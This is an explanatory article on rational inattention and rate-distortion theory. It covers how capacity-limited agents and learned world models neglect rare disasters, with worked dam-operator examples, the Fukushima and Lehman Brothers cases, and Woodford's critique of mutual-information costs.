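# What capacity-limited world models neglect, according to rational inattention theory

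## Rational inattention and learned world models

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people and organisations behave when they cannot process all the information available to them. The theory assumes that they learn whatever most increases their expected payoff and ignore the rest. The macroeconomist Christopher Sims developed it to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. Economists have since applied it to finance, labour economics and the study of voters, and recently to machine learning, where a system with a limited number of parameters can represent only part of the world.

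Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, formulated the idea as the constraint that an agent's actions can depend on its observations only through a channel of finite capacity. Most people, as Sims (2006) noted in *Rational Inattention*, come across far more information relevant to their economic lives than they respond to. The information is available to them, but they lack the capacity to process it. Sims distinguished this from cases where the information does not exist until somebody pays to produce it, such as a clinical trial of a new drug. A trial with even odds of success yields one bit of information, as much as checking whether it is raining when the odds of rain are even, but the number of bits does not help in deciding whether to run the trial.

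### Attention in bits

The bit comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Suppose rain falls in a town on half of all days, without any pattern. The entropy of tomorrow's weather, which measures how uncertain it is, is then one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible outcomes x. If a resident hears a forecast that is right nine times in ten, the two outcomes now have probabilities of 90% and 10% for her, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. The forecast has therefore reduced her uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average. This average reduction is the mutual information between forecast and weather, I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S), where S is the forecast.

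Capacity is an upper limit on mutual information. A resident who can process at most 0.53 bits a day about the weather can be right on at most nine days in ten, whichever forecast she listens to and however well she interprets it.

Entropy depends only on probabilities. If rain fell on one day in a hundred, the entropy of tomorrow's weather would be 0.08 bits, whether the rain was harmless or flooded the town. The damage enters the theory separately, through the payoff.

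### A fixed limit or a price

Economists write the agent's problem in two standard forms. In Sims's original version, capacity is fixed, and the agent maximises expected payoff subject to I(X;S) ≤ κ, where κ is the limit in bits. In the other version, the agent can process any amount of information, and it maximises expected payoff minus λ·I(X;S), where λ is the amount deducted per unit of information.

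The town can illustrate both. Suppose the resident also wants to know about frost, which is also fifty-fifty and independent of rain. She loses 10 if she guesses wrong about rain and 1 if she guesses wrong about frost, and she has one bit of capacity for the two questions together. If she splits it evenly, she errs on 11% of days on each question and loses 1.21 a day on average. If she uses it all on rain, she never errs on rain, guesses blindly about frost, and loses 0.50 on average. Her average loss is lowest, at 0.42, when she uses about 0.95 bits on rain and 0.05 on frost. She then errs on 0.5% of days on rain and 37% on frost.

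At that best split, a little extra capacity would lower her loss by about 1.3 per bit, whichever question she used it on. This rate is the marginal value of capacity, which Sims calls the shadow price of capacity. If it differed between the two questions, she could lower her loss by moving capacity from one to the other. The rate also connects the two forms of the problem, because a resident with no fixed limit, but with a penalty of λ = 1.3 per bit added to her loss, would choose the same split.

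The two forms make different predictions when the stakes change. If the cost of both kinds of error doubles, the resident with a fixed limit behaves as before, since only the ratio between the costs affects her split. The resident who pays per bit now acquires about 1.17 bits, and her errors on frost fall from 37% to 26%. On some tasks, real people seem to behave more like the second resident. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged whether a display of 100 balls held 49 red ones or 51. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned a 5% chance of a cash prize, and 75% of the time when it earned a 95% chance. The evidence against a fixed limit was weak in another task, where participants judged the size of an angle.

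Inattention can also be total. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, work through the case of a manager whose best price moves one for one with some cost. The cost varies with variance σ², and the manager loses r times the square of any pricing error. The optimal weight on news about the cost is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ / (2rσ²)),

where 1 means full attention and 0 means none. Attention rises with the stakes r and with the uncertainty σ², and falls with the price λ. Once 2rσ² drops to λ or below, the manager ignores the cost altogether.

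A lopsided expectation can have the same effect. In another of the review's examples, an employer decides whether to hire applicants who are either good or bad. The employer gains as much from hiring a good applicant as it loses from hiring a bad one. When roughly nine in ten applicants are good, the employer hires everyone without evaluating them. The employer knows how often applicants are bad, but at those stakes, finding out which ones are bad isn't worth the effort.

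### The engineering version

Engineers know the fixed-limit problem as rate–distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression. A source X, say a piece of music, has to pass into a shorter description Z, and a distortion function d(X,Z) scores how much the loss of fidelity matters. The distortion–rate function, as Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) define it in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, is the least average distortion achievable when the description carries at most R bits about the source:

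D(R) = min E[d(X,Z)] subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R.

If distortion is the share of wrong guesses about the town's rain, D is 50% at zero bits, 11% at half a bit and zero at one bit. The same curve also gives the fewest bits needed for a required accuracy. The distortion measure d determines what gets discarded. For example, an MP3 file leaves out frequencies that humans can't hear, which works well for human listeners but poorly for people studying bat calls.

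### From agents to learned predictors

From here on, a world model means a learned system that predicts what will be observed next, or what would follow from an action. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. An AI weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. A robot's world model might predict where a cup will end up if the arm pushes it. All of them are smaller than what they model. A language model with seven billion parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 112 billion bits, about 14 gigabytes, and developers train such models on trillions of word fragments.

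The pieces of the economic theory carry over roughly as follows.

| Rational inattention | Learned world model | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Context, and what follows it | The text so far and its continuation |
| Signal | Stored bits | What the parameters retain from training |
| Action | Prediction | Probabilities for the next word |
| Payoff | Training loss, with the sign reversed | Minus the log loss |
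| Capacity | Parameters | Their number and precision |

Most language models train on log loss, which serves as their payoff and equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The penalty is one bit if the model gave the next word a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave it one eighth. The true probabilities minimise the average penalty. But plain log loss doesn't account for the practical consequences of an error. A wrong figure in a drug dose gets the same penalty as a wrong adjective in a film review if the model gave the right answer the same probability in both cases. Under this objective, a part of the world merits more capacity the more often it comes up and the more bits the stored knowledge would take off the penalty each time. Developers can make consequences count by weighting some errors more heavily.

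There is some direct evidence that training compresses information in the way the theory requires. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal representations of OLMo2 7B, an open language model, during training, and measured how much information they carried about the input text and about the text that follows. In an ideal compression, every bit kept about the input is also a bit about what follows. The representations first gained information about what follows, then slowly lost information about the input and moved towards the ideal. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters had difficulty compressing late in training. These results support the general picture, but the evidence is somewhat indirect here because the study measured what a network keeps of the passage it is processing, rather than which facts about the world its parameters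 store.

The mapping is also loose because nobody inside the system chooses what to attend to. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on batches of examples, so the claim can only be that the finished model behaves as if it had allocated its attention well. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, defend this "as if" reading on the ground that modern networks are too complicated to analyse from their workings. One can still change the loss function and test whether the predictions change as an optimising agent's would, which they did with a chest X-ray classifier. They treat the loss as known and the costs of information as hidden, and call the hidden costs pseudo-costs because they need not correspond to computing time or money. So a fixed number of parameters does not settle which form of the problem applies. The training procedure may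 favour simple solutions, and a network with spare capacity can then behave as though each bit of information had a cost.

The "as if" reading is most plausible for repeated decisions. Maćkowiak and colleagues conjecture that rational inattention best describes choices people have made often enough to settle on a good strategy, perhaps through gradual learning or by chance. In their example, a driver has a practised habit of looking for road signs, but when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, the driver is unlikely to pick out at once exactly the information that would help most. Training also involves a huge amount of repetition, which supports applying the theory to learned models, but it repeats common contexts far more than rare ones. The assumption that the model has allocated its capacity well is therefore weakest for the rare events that matter most here, and some neglect that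 looks like a sensible use of limited capacity may only be unfinished learning.

Sims's distinction between ignored and missing information also applies here. If a kind of disaster never occurred in the training data, and nothing in the data would let a model infer it, the model's ignorance of it comes from missing information rather than inattention, and more capacity would not help.

### What it means to neglect an event

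"Neglect" can refer to at least three different failures, and a predictor may show one without the others. If a river floods on one day in a thousand, a model might give the flood too low a probability, such as one in a million. Or it might have the frequency right but store no detail about what follows, such as which roads go under first and how long the water stays. Or it might have both the probability and the detail, but the system that uses its predictions gives the same advice on flood days as on dry ones. The employer who hires everybody is an example of the third failure, with correct beliefs about how common bad applicants are but no action that depends on them.

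Storing the probability of a flood usually takes little capacity, since it may take only a number. Storing the details of how a flood unfolds takes much more. Suppose that knowing these details would save a model 20 bits of log loss each time a flood occurred. If floods occur on one day in a thousand, that knowledge saves an average of 0.02 bits a day. If floods were a thousand times rarer, it would save a thousandth as much but take the same number of parameters to store.

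That comparison depends on when attention occurs. Attention in advance means processing and storing information before anybody knows which contingency, or possible situation, will arise. Examples are an evacuation plan for a flood and a fact held in a model's parameters. This takes resources whether or not the situation arises. Attention on the spot means processing information once the situation has arisen, as when a resident reads the river gauge during a storm, or a language model works from a flood bulletin that a user has pasted into its context. This takes resources only if there is a flood. Maćkowiak and colleagues say the theory can specify when private agents and policymakers do too little to prepare, a form of attention in advance, for a financial crisis or a pandemic.

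Researchers therefore have to find out what each predictor drops to fit its capacity, and whether that includes rare catastrophes. If it does, a harder question is which observable signs would distinguish limited capacity from a gap in the data or a fault in training, since any of the three could cause the same omission.

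## Planning for rare disasters with limited capacity

An emergency plan is an example of attention given to an event before it happens. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011) asked how much of this planning an agent with limited capacity would do. A later version, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018), proposes a view of crises in which a rare event occurs, people are "consciously unprepared" and act badly, and their actions lead to catastrophe. The agents in the model know how likely the event is but don't know in detail what to do when it happens.

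### The set-up

Suppose a dam operator must write instructions today for how far to open the gates tomorrow, one for normal times and one for an extreme flood. There will be no time to think tomorrow, and her staff will carry out whichever instruction applies.

In each regime, the right gate opening is some z that she doesn't know. Initially, she treats z as normally distributed with variance Σ. If she writes down a, she loses δ(a − z)², so δ measures the stakes. Her best choice of a is her best estimate of z, which makes her expected loss in that regime δΩ, where Ω is the variance that remains after she studies the question.

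Study uses up capacity. If she spends κᵣ bits on the rare flood, the variance there falls from Σᵣ to Ωᵣ = Σᵣ·2^(−2κᵣ), so every bit cuts what remains to a quarter. The same holds for the κₙ bits she spends on normal times. She has κ bits in all, the two regimes have probabilities pᵣ and pₙ, and she minimises

pᵣδᵣΣᵣ·2^(−2κᵣ) + pₙδₙΣₙ·2^(−2κₙ), subject to κᵣ + κₙ ≤ κ.

The decision-maker has all the information she needs, and a good instruction is no harder to carry out than a bad one. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt built the model this way because they think people in recent crises could have known what to do but had not thought it through.

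The town resident who divided one bit between rain and frost faced both questions every day, whereas the dam operator will use only one of her two instructions. A bit devoted to the flood takes up as much of her capacity as a bit devoted to normal times, but it helps her only if the flood comes.

### The allocation rule

One more bit on the flood lowers the operator's overall expected loss at a rate of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, times pᵣδᵣΩᵣ, the probability-weighted loss that still remains there. The same formula applies to normal times. As with rain and frost, the two rates are equal at the best split:

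pᵣδᵣΩᵣ = pₙδₙΩₙ.

Putting in the expressions for the variances gives the number of bits she spends on the flood:

κᵣ = κ/2 + ¼ log₂(pᵣδᵣΣᵣ / pₙδₙΣₙ).

When this comes out negative, she spends nothing on the flood. That happens if κ is below ½ log₂(pₙδₙΣₙ / pᵣδᵣΣᵣ), because even the first sliver of attention to the flood is then worth less than the last sliver she gives to normal times. Economists call this a corner solution. (At the opposite corner, where the formula exceeds κ, she plans only for the flood.)

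When she divides her capacity between both regimes, the equality also implies that her expected loss in a flood, divided by her expected loss in normal times, equals pₙ/pᵣ. If a flood is a thousand times less likely than normal times, she expects to lose a thousand times as much from her own mistakes when it comes. Neither the stakes nor her capacity affects this ratio. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt therefore point out that making good decisions in normal times is no sign that a person will make good decisions in unusual times.

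### A one-in-a-thousand event

Suppose the flood has a probability of 0.001, and stakes and initial variances are 1 in both regimes. The operator ignores the flood if her capacity is below about 5 bits. With 6 bits, she allocates about 0.5 to the flood and 5.5 to normal times. Her expected loss is 0.0005 in normal times and 0.49 in a flood, about half what it would be without preparation.

If mistakes in a flood cost 100 times as much, she starts paying attention to it at about 1.7 bits.

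| Capacity (bits) | Bits on the flood, equal stakes | Ratio of losses, flood to normal | Bits on the flood, stakes 100 times higher | Ratio of losses, flood to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 0.2 | 999 |
| 4 | 0 | 256 | 1.2 | 999 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 999 | 2.2 | 999 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 999 | 4.2 | 999 |

The ratio of losses is less than a thousandfold when the flood gets no attention. An operator with one bit does badly in both regimes. As her capacity grows, she first improves only her plan for normal times, and the ratio rises until it reaches 999. After that, she divides each extra bit evenly between the two instructions. Neglect caused by limited capacity should therefore shrink once capacity passes a threshold, although the ratio of losses stays the same.

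Stakes and probability enter the rule only as a product, together with the initial uncertainty. An event ten times rarer gets the same attention if mistakes in it are ten times as harmful (apart from a tiny change in the probability of normal times). If a mistake in the flood were 999 times as harmful as one in normal times, the operator would divide her capacity equally. So the model implies that agents with limited capacity overlook rare catastrophes whose stakes, as the agents experience them, are too low to make up for the rarity, not that they overlook rare catastrophes in general.

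Higher stakes still increase the operator's expected loss in a flood. With 6 bits and stakes of 100, the variance of her error in a flood is a tenth of what it was at equal stakes, but an error of the same size does 100 times as much harm, so her expected loss is ten times as high. Her loss in normal times is also ten times as high, because she has moved capacity from normal times to floods.

Some theories of limited thinking lead to the opposite emphasis. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) modelled people who judge an action by simulating a few of its outcomes, and concluded that people with little time should over-represent the most important outcomes relative to more probable but less important ones. Their result is compatible with the allocation rule, since both give more attention to high-stakes outcomes. A language model trained on plain log loss, which ignores the harm a mistake would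 do, is closer to the case of equal stakes. Experiments are needed to find out how such a model stores rare facts.

### Limited liability

The operator may not bear the whole loss from a disaster. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and a manager who causes a disaster may lose little more than a job. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model limited liability as a lower bound on the agent's payoff, so once an error is large enough to reach that bound, a larger error does not reduce the payoff further.

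Even if the floor is equally generous in both regimes, it reduces preparation for the rare one. The operator already plans less carefully for the flood, so her errors there are larger and more likely to reach the floor. In the six-bit example with equal stakes, suppose the law caps her loss at the loss from an error of 1.22 times the initial standard deviation. Her errors in normal times never come close to that. In a flood, her original plan would miss by more than that in about 8% of cases, and the cap removes about 40% of the benefit of planning for it slightly more carefully. She therefore cuts her attention to the flood from 0.51 bits to 0.19.

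Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove the effect for caps no tighter than this one. The effect is stronger if the flood is bad for the operator whatever she does, because she then starts closer to the floor.

A companion note, *Information Processing and Limited Liability* (2011), replaces the fixed number of bits with a penalty of λ per bit. Limited liability again reduces the amount of information the agent processes, especially about very bad and very unlikely events. Under a fixed capacity, the two plans compete for bits, so higher stakes in normal times reduce the attention given to the flood. When there is a penalty per bit instead, the operator considers each plan separately. Without limited liability, she studies the flood if 1.39·pᵣδᵣΣᵣ is greater than λ, whatever is at stake on ordinary days.

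### Doing what others do

Sometimes the best action depends on what other people do. Economists call actions strategic complements when each person wants to move in the same direction as everyone else. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model the best action as a weighted average, with weight γ on the average action of others and 1 − γ on the circumstances.

If others have not thought about floods, their average response to one will hardly vary with the circumstances, so somebody who wants to match them has less reason to study the circumstances. This happens in both regimes, but the effect is stronger in the one people already think about less, so the same γ in both makes the split of attention more extreme. In the six-bit example, attention to the flood falls from 0.51 bits at γ = 0 to 0.34 at γ = 0.3 and disappears at about γ = 0.51. At very high values of γ, a small change in the probability of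 the flood can shift everybody's attention at once, and there can be more than one equilibrium. If people prefer to do the opposite of others, the split becomes more even.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt gave several reasons for such conformity. Policymakers on a committee have to push a common agenda to get anything adopted. Firms punish managers less for failing when other firms are failing too, and academics like to work on the same topics as other academics.

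### When normal practice helps in an emergency

So far, the operator has learned nothing about floods from working out a good plan for normal times. If the right gate openings for normal times and floods are correlated, some of what she learns about normal times also applies to floods.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt solved this case numerically for a rare event with probability 0.01, with equal stakes and variances of 1. They chose the capacity, which works out at about 3.3 bits, so that without any correlation the agent reduces the variance in normal times to 0.01. The variance in the rare event then stays at 0.99, so the agent has learned almost nothing about it. As the correlation rises, the loss in the rare event falls slowly at first, because the benefit depends on the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 removes only about 9% of the loss, while 0.9 removes about 80%.

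A learned predictor needs little extra capacity to model a disaster unless the disaster follows different rules from ordinary events, in which case it needs separate capacity for those rules.

### The missing page at Fukushima

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's main example is the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on the coast of Japan owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Without cooling, the fuel overheated, and steam and hydrogen built up. Workers decided to lower the pressure in Unit 1 by venting gas, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing this without electricity. They improvised through the night and saw the pressure fall at about 2:30 the next afternoon. Shortly afterwards,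 a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt interpret the missing instructions as a corner solution, κᵣ = 0. They attribute it to the event's low probability, TEPCO's limited liability, and the weak connection between running a plant day to day and managing an emergency. They also argue that the event was improbable but not unthinkable. An earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and this came up at a June 2009 meeting that TEPCO officials attended.

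*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), which drew on interviews with 1,167 people, broadly supports this account. Diagrams and documents on venting were incomplete or missing, and the accident manual relied on staff being able to read the reactor's instruments, which a long blackout made impossible. The nuclear regulator had told operators that they did not need to plan for a station blackout because it was unlikely and they had other safeguards, and it then had the operators draft the justification.

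TEPCO had considered venting, however. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes hardened vents that operators can use from the main control room to release pressure. TEPCO later acknowledged that its accident procedures depended on equipment and power sources that the tsunami had disabled. The company had neglected the case in which it needed the vents but had no power to operate them.

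The commission's account of why this happened fits limited attention less well. TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. According to the commission, TEPCO fought new safety rules because they would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in any lawsuits, and it used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable. A company with unlimited capacity to think might have done the same if most of the damage would fall on other people.

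That makes limited liability the more convincing part of the explanation. The commission found that the law did not clearly specify operators' responsibility for a nuclear disaster. In a later review, the International House of Japan (2026) recalls a similar argument from a separate 2012 investigation, that private companies could excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards, because they were carrying out national policy.

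A better page on venting also might not have helped much. According to TEPCO's own analysis, which the commission reproduces, core damage in Unit 1 began at about 6:50 p.m. on 11 March, nearly 20 hours before the venting. Earlier venting might still have limited what followed. But the commission concluded that, given the poor training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power. Better preparation would have included equipment and drills, which cost money, whereas in the model a good plan costs almost nothing to carry out.

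In the 2012 version of their paper, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt stressed conformity, arguing that companies suffer less for failing when others fail too. By 2014 they emphasized limited liability instead and called conformity only a possible factor. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from a single accident.

### Lehman Brothers

Policymakers and bankers spent the weekend before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 mostly trying to arrange a sale, and gave little time to what they would do if nobody bought the bank. From the prices of insurance against default, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt estimated that Lehman's chance of defaulting within a year averaged 0.2% before August 2007 and 3% from then until the last trading day before the collapse. In the 2012 version of their paper, they put a reasonable estimate at one in ten by the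 time that weekend's meeting began.

With a 10% probability of collapse, the allocation rule would have split attention evenly if mistakes after a collapse were nine times as damaging as mistakes in arranging a sale. The actual ratio was probably much larger. Low probability can explain the years without a plan, but it doesn't fully explain the neglect on that final weekend. Another reason might be that policymakers bore little of the loss themselves.

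### When more preparation would be better

The basic model does not imply that people prepare too little. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt compare the agents' choices with those of a social planner, an imaginary authority that can direct everyone's attention but cannot increase anyone's capacity. If agents bear their own losses in full and do not affect one another, the planner chooses the same split of attention as they do, even when that means giving none to the flood. The operator will regret her choice if the flood comes, although it was the best one available beforehand.

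Limited liability breaks this agreement, because society still suffers the part of the loss that the agent escapes. In the earlier example, the planner would want the operator to devote 0.51 bits to the flood, but the operator chooses 0.19. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt therefore see a case for requiring people to plan for disasters. A bank's owners could require its managers to prepare for severe stress, and regulators could require a "living will", a plan for an orderly winding down of the bank. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced such a rule in the United States.

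When people want to conform, they may pay too little attention to a rare event, too much, or the right amount, depending on the payoffs. If they think harder about floods, their average action follows the circumstances more closely. This benefits everyone directly, but it also makes the average harder to predict for anyone who wants to match it. The finding that attention could be too low, too high, or right assumes that people would act efficiently if they were perfectly informed.

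### Assumptions behind the results

The basic model assumes that agents know the probabilities. In an extension, they learn them from experience. They start with the correct estimate of 1% for an event that has not yet happened, and after 100 quiet periods their estimate has fallen to 0.5%. The chance of a quiet spell that long is more than one in three. The agents prepare less as the spell goes on. When the event occurs, their estimate rises back to 1% and they attend to the risk again, but too late to prepare for that event.

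The exact formulas depend on normal distributions and quadratic losses. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt checked numerically that limited liability still reduces preparation when agents can choose signals of any shape. The quadratic loss is harder to defend. It reasonably approximates many payoffs near the best action, but an unprepared agent in a disaster may be far from it, and real damage can jump at a threshold, as when water flows over a dam.

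Agents in the model also cannot make the disaster less likely. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt defend this assumption by arguing that nuclear emergencies and bank failures will remain possible whatever people do. But much of the Japanese commission's criticism was about prevention, including reinforcements that TEPCO never made.

Finally, agents in the basic model cannot think once the event has begun. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt relax this by giving agents some extra bits to use after they learn which regime they are in. The extra bits shrink the remaining variance by the same factor in both regimes, so the split of advance attention doesn't change. This result requires the advance capacity to be fixed and to have no other use. If the operator paid for each bit of preparation, being able to think later would make each one worth less to her, and she would buy fewer. The answer can change more radically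 if agents can defer all their attention until the event arrives.

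## Noticing rare disasters when attention can be paid on the spot

Suppose the dam operator no longer has to write her instructions a day ahead, and can instead study the river at the gates each morning before she acts. She can gather as much information as she likes, but each unit reduces her payoff by λ. The standard model of rational inattention predicts that she will notice even very rare disasters, as long as the loss from missing one is large enough relative to λ.

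The prediction follows because the model measures information as mutual information, which is an average over states. If a dangerous flood comes on one day in a thousand, the news of a flood carries about 10 bits, but she rarely receives it. On all other days, the news that nothing is wrong carries 0.0014 bits. A perfect daily warning therefore uses only 0.011 bits a day on average, whereas a written flood plan takes up its full share of her capacity even if no flood ever comes.

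### Which actions the operator ever takes

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out how an agent who pays for information chooses from a list of actions. In state ω, she takes action a with probability

P(a|ω) = P(a)·exp(u(a,ω)/λ) / Σ_b P(b)·exp(u(b,ω)/λ),

where u(a,ω) is the payoff and P(a) is the share of all days on which she takes action a. Here λ is the price per nat, a unit based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. If information is nearly free, she almost always takes the best action. If it is very expensive, she does whatever seemed best before she looked at the river. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes her behaviour in the same way as dividing λ by ten.

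The formula doesn't determine which actions she ever takes, because P(a) is itself part of her strategy. An action with P(a) = 0 has probability zero in every state. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, points out that choosing any single option every time would satisfy the formula, however bad the option. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the missing condition. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proves it again in a more general setting. At the best strategy, every available action satisfies

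Σ_ω μ(ω)·exp(u(a,ω)/λ) / [Σ_b P(b)·exp(u(b,ω)/λ)] ≤ 1,

where μ(ω) is the probability of the state, and the two sides are equal for any action she sometimes takes. Engh interprets the logarithm of the left-hand side as the gain from shifting a little probability towards action a. The gain is zero for the actions she sometimes takes. If it is negative for an action, she never takes that action.

The condition can exclude unlikely options completely. Dean applies it to a search for the one good item in a set. Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of four valves is faulty, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and must replace one. If replacing the faulty valve is worth 3λ, she never picks the 1% valve and learns nothing about it. If it is worth 5λ, she considers all four.

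### Protect or carry on

The operator's daily decision can be reduced to two actions. "Carry on" costs nothing in normal times and L in a catastrophe. "Protect" costs c in normal times and nothing in a catastrophe. A catastrophe has probability p. Suppose she always carries on. Putting these payoffs into the condition shows that this is her best strategy if

(1 − p)·exp(−c/λ) + p·exp(L/λ) ≤ 1.

With c = λ = 1, the thresholds are as follows.

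| Loss in a catastrophe, L | Without information, she protects every day if p is above | With information at price λ, she never protects if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 in a billion |

Doubling the loss from 10 to 20 makes her alert to catastrophes about 22,000 times rarer. In the previous section, where she planned in advance, doubling the loss would have offset only a halving of the probability.

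Recognising a catastrophe takes about ln(1/p) nats on the day it happens, which lowers her utility by λ·ln(1/p) but prevents a loss of L. Both effects occur with probability p, so that weighting cancels, and recognition is worthwhile roughly when L is greater than λ·ln(1/p). If the catastrophe becomes ten times rarer, this threshold rises by only 2.3λ. The weighting doesn't cancel for a plan made in advance, because she spends attention on it whether or not the catastrophe happens.

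With p = 0.001 and L = 10, the left-hand side of the condition is about 22, far above 1. Under her best strategy, the operator protects on 97% of catastrophe days and raises a false alarm on about one normal day in 1,800. She uses less than 0.01 bits of information a day. Her average daily loss, including the penalty for information, is 0.0074, compared with 0.0100 if she always carried on.

The threshold depends heavily on λ, the cost of information. If λ doubles to 2, the threshold at L = 10 rises from about 3 in 100,000 to nearly 3 in 1,000. The loss from a false alarm matters much less. Even if protecting in normal times were ruinous, the threshold at λ = 1 would rise only from 2.9 to 4.5 in 100,000. The employer who hired everybody faced the same kind of decision. Mistakes did too little harm, relative to λ, to justify evaluating anyone.

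This doesn't prove that limited attention is harmless, because the result depends on two assumptions. First, "protect" is a ready-made action that works perfectly, so the operator only has to notice the catastrophe. She doesn't have to know how far to open each gate, which was the problem when she planned in advance. Second, she can ask any question about the river, including "Is this a catastrophe?", and only the information in the answer uses up her limited attention. The second assumption has attracted the most criticism.

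### Woodford's objection

Shaw and Shaw (1977) briefly showed four people one of three letters, E, T or V, at one of eight positions around a circle and asked them to name the letter. The participants knew how likely each position was. When all positions were equally likely, three of the four did about equally well everywhere. When Shaw and Shaw made the top and bottom positions the most likely, those three did better there and worse at the far left and right, where letters appeared least often. The layout was symmetrical and encouraged people to keep looking at the centre, so the change probably came from how they processed the image rather than where they looked.

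Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, showed that a price on mutual information cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a participant always notices where the letter is but misreads it with probability eᵢ at position i, which has probability πᵢ. Apart from terms she can't change, that position adds

πᵢ·(eᵢ − θ·h(eᵢ))

to her total cost, where θ is the price of information and h(eᵢ) measures how random her answers are. The probability πᵢ multiplies everything inside the brackets, so it has no effect on the best error rate, and she should be equally accurate at every position. A fixed limit on mutual information does no better. It predicts higher accuracy everywhere in the uneven round, because a more predictable position leaves more capacity for the letter.

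The same thing happens whenever several states call for the same response. Dean notes that under mutual information, moving probability from one such state to another does not change behaviour. An operator who would respond the same way to a storm flood and a much rarer flood from a burst dam would recognise both equally well.

Woodford proposed charging for the most information a system could carry under any probabilities, instead of what it carries on average under the actual ones:

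C = max over π of I(π).

A perfect flood warning then requires one bit of capacity a day, however rare floods are, because the same gauge could deliver a full bit a day in a place where half of all days had floods. This seems closer to what a human guard does. The theorem linking mutual information to message length concerns long runs of cases encoded together. An operator who has to decide every morning can't wait a thousand mornings and then ask about them all at once, so she has to look at the gauge each day, even when the river is low.

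To test his proposal, Woodford estimated each participant's price of capacity from the round with equally likely positions and used it to predict the other round. For the three participants who had at first attended evenly to all positions, the results were at least 10¹⁵ times as likely under his proposal as under mutual information. Mutual information did better for the fourth, but neither theory fitted that person well. This is strong evidence against mutual information in this task, but it comes from only four people.

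Woodford's cost greatly changes the protect-or-carry-on decision. With c = θ = 1, the operator never protects if the probability of a catastrophe is below about 10% at L = 3, 3% at L = 10 or 1.6% at L = 20. For rare catastrophes, pL has to exceed about 0.32 before she pays any attention. Stakes therefore have a roughly linear effect, as they did for plans made in advance, even though she decides on the day. The result depends on whether the ability to recognise a catastrophe carries an information cost on days without one.

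Simsek (2012), in *Discussion of "Inattentive Valuation and Reference Dependent Choice" by Michael Woodford*, called the letter experiment "a bit misleading" as a case against mutual information. The position of a letter has no bearing on which answer is correct. Under mutual information, the prior does affect accuracy when somebody has to identify the rare state itself. Simsek illustrated this with a person guessing whether a digit is 1 or 0. Similarly, at p = 0.001 and L = 10, the operator misses 3% of catastrophes but raises a false alarm on only 0.06% of normal days, although a missed catastrophe is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Simsek also doubted that a limit based on human biology would apply to agents such as firms. The same doubt applies to machines, whose limits have to be measured separately.

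Woodford's other evidence comes from vision. Laughlin (1981) found that a cell in the blowfly's eye distinguishes most finely among the levels of contrast that the fly meets most often. If the limit were on mutual information and the fly's goal were to minimise squared error for a normally distributed quantity, its best code would be equally precise everywhere, including the far tails. With a limit of half a bit on Woodford's measure, the best code for brightness has only three values, roughly "dark", "moderate" and "bright". An extraordinarily bright scene then usually gets the same label as a fairly bright one.

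### Preparation that costs the same for every state

In *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, Sundaresan (2022) uses a simplified form of Woodford's cost to explain why uncertainty stays high after a surprise. Suppose an investor knows the odds that the stock market will rise or fall tomorrow, and studies what would follow each outcome, such as whether a fall would be followed by another the day after. The more she prepares for an outcome, the more confident she will be about what comes next if it happens. Preparing takes the same effort for either outcome, but the expected benefit is proportional to the outcome's probability.

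Let pₜ be the probability of the likelier outcome. The investor makes no preparation at all for the rarer one if

1 − pₜ < c′(½) / (β·U′(½)).

Here c′(½) is the marginal cost of preparing when she has not yet prepared at all, U′(½) is the marginal benefit of being better informed at that point, and β is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. If the right-hand side is 0.2, she ignores any outcome with a probability below 20%.

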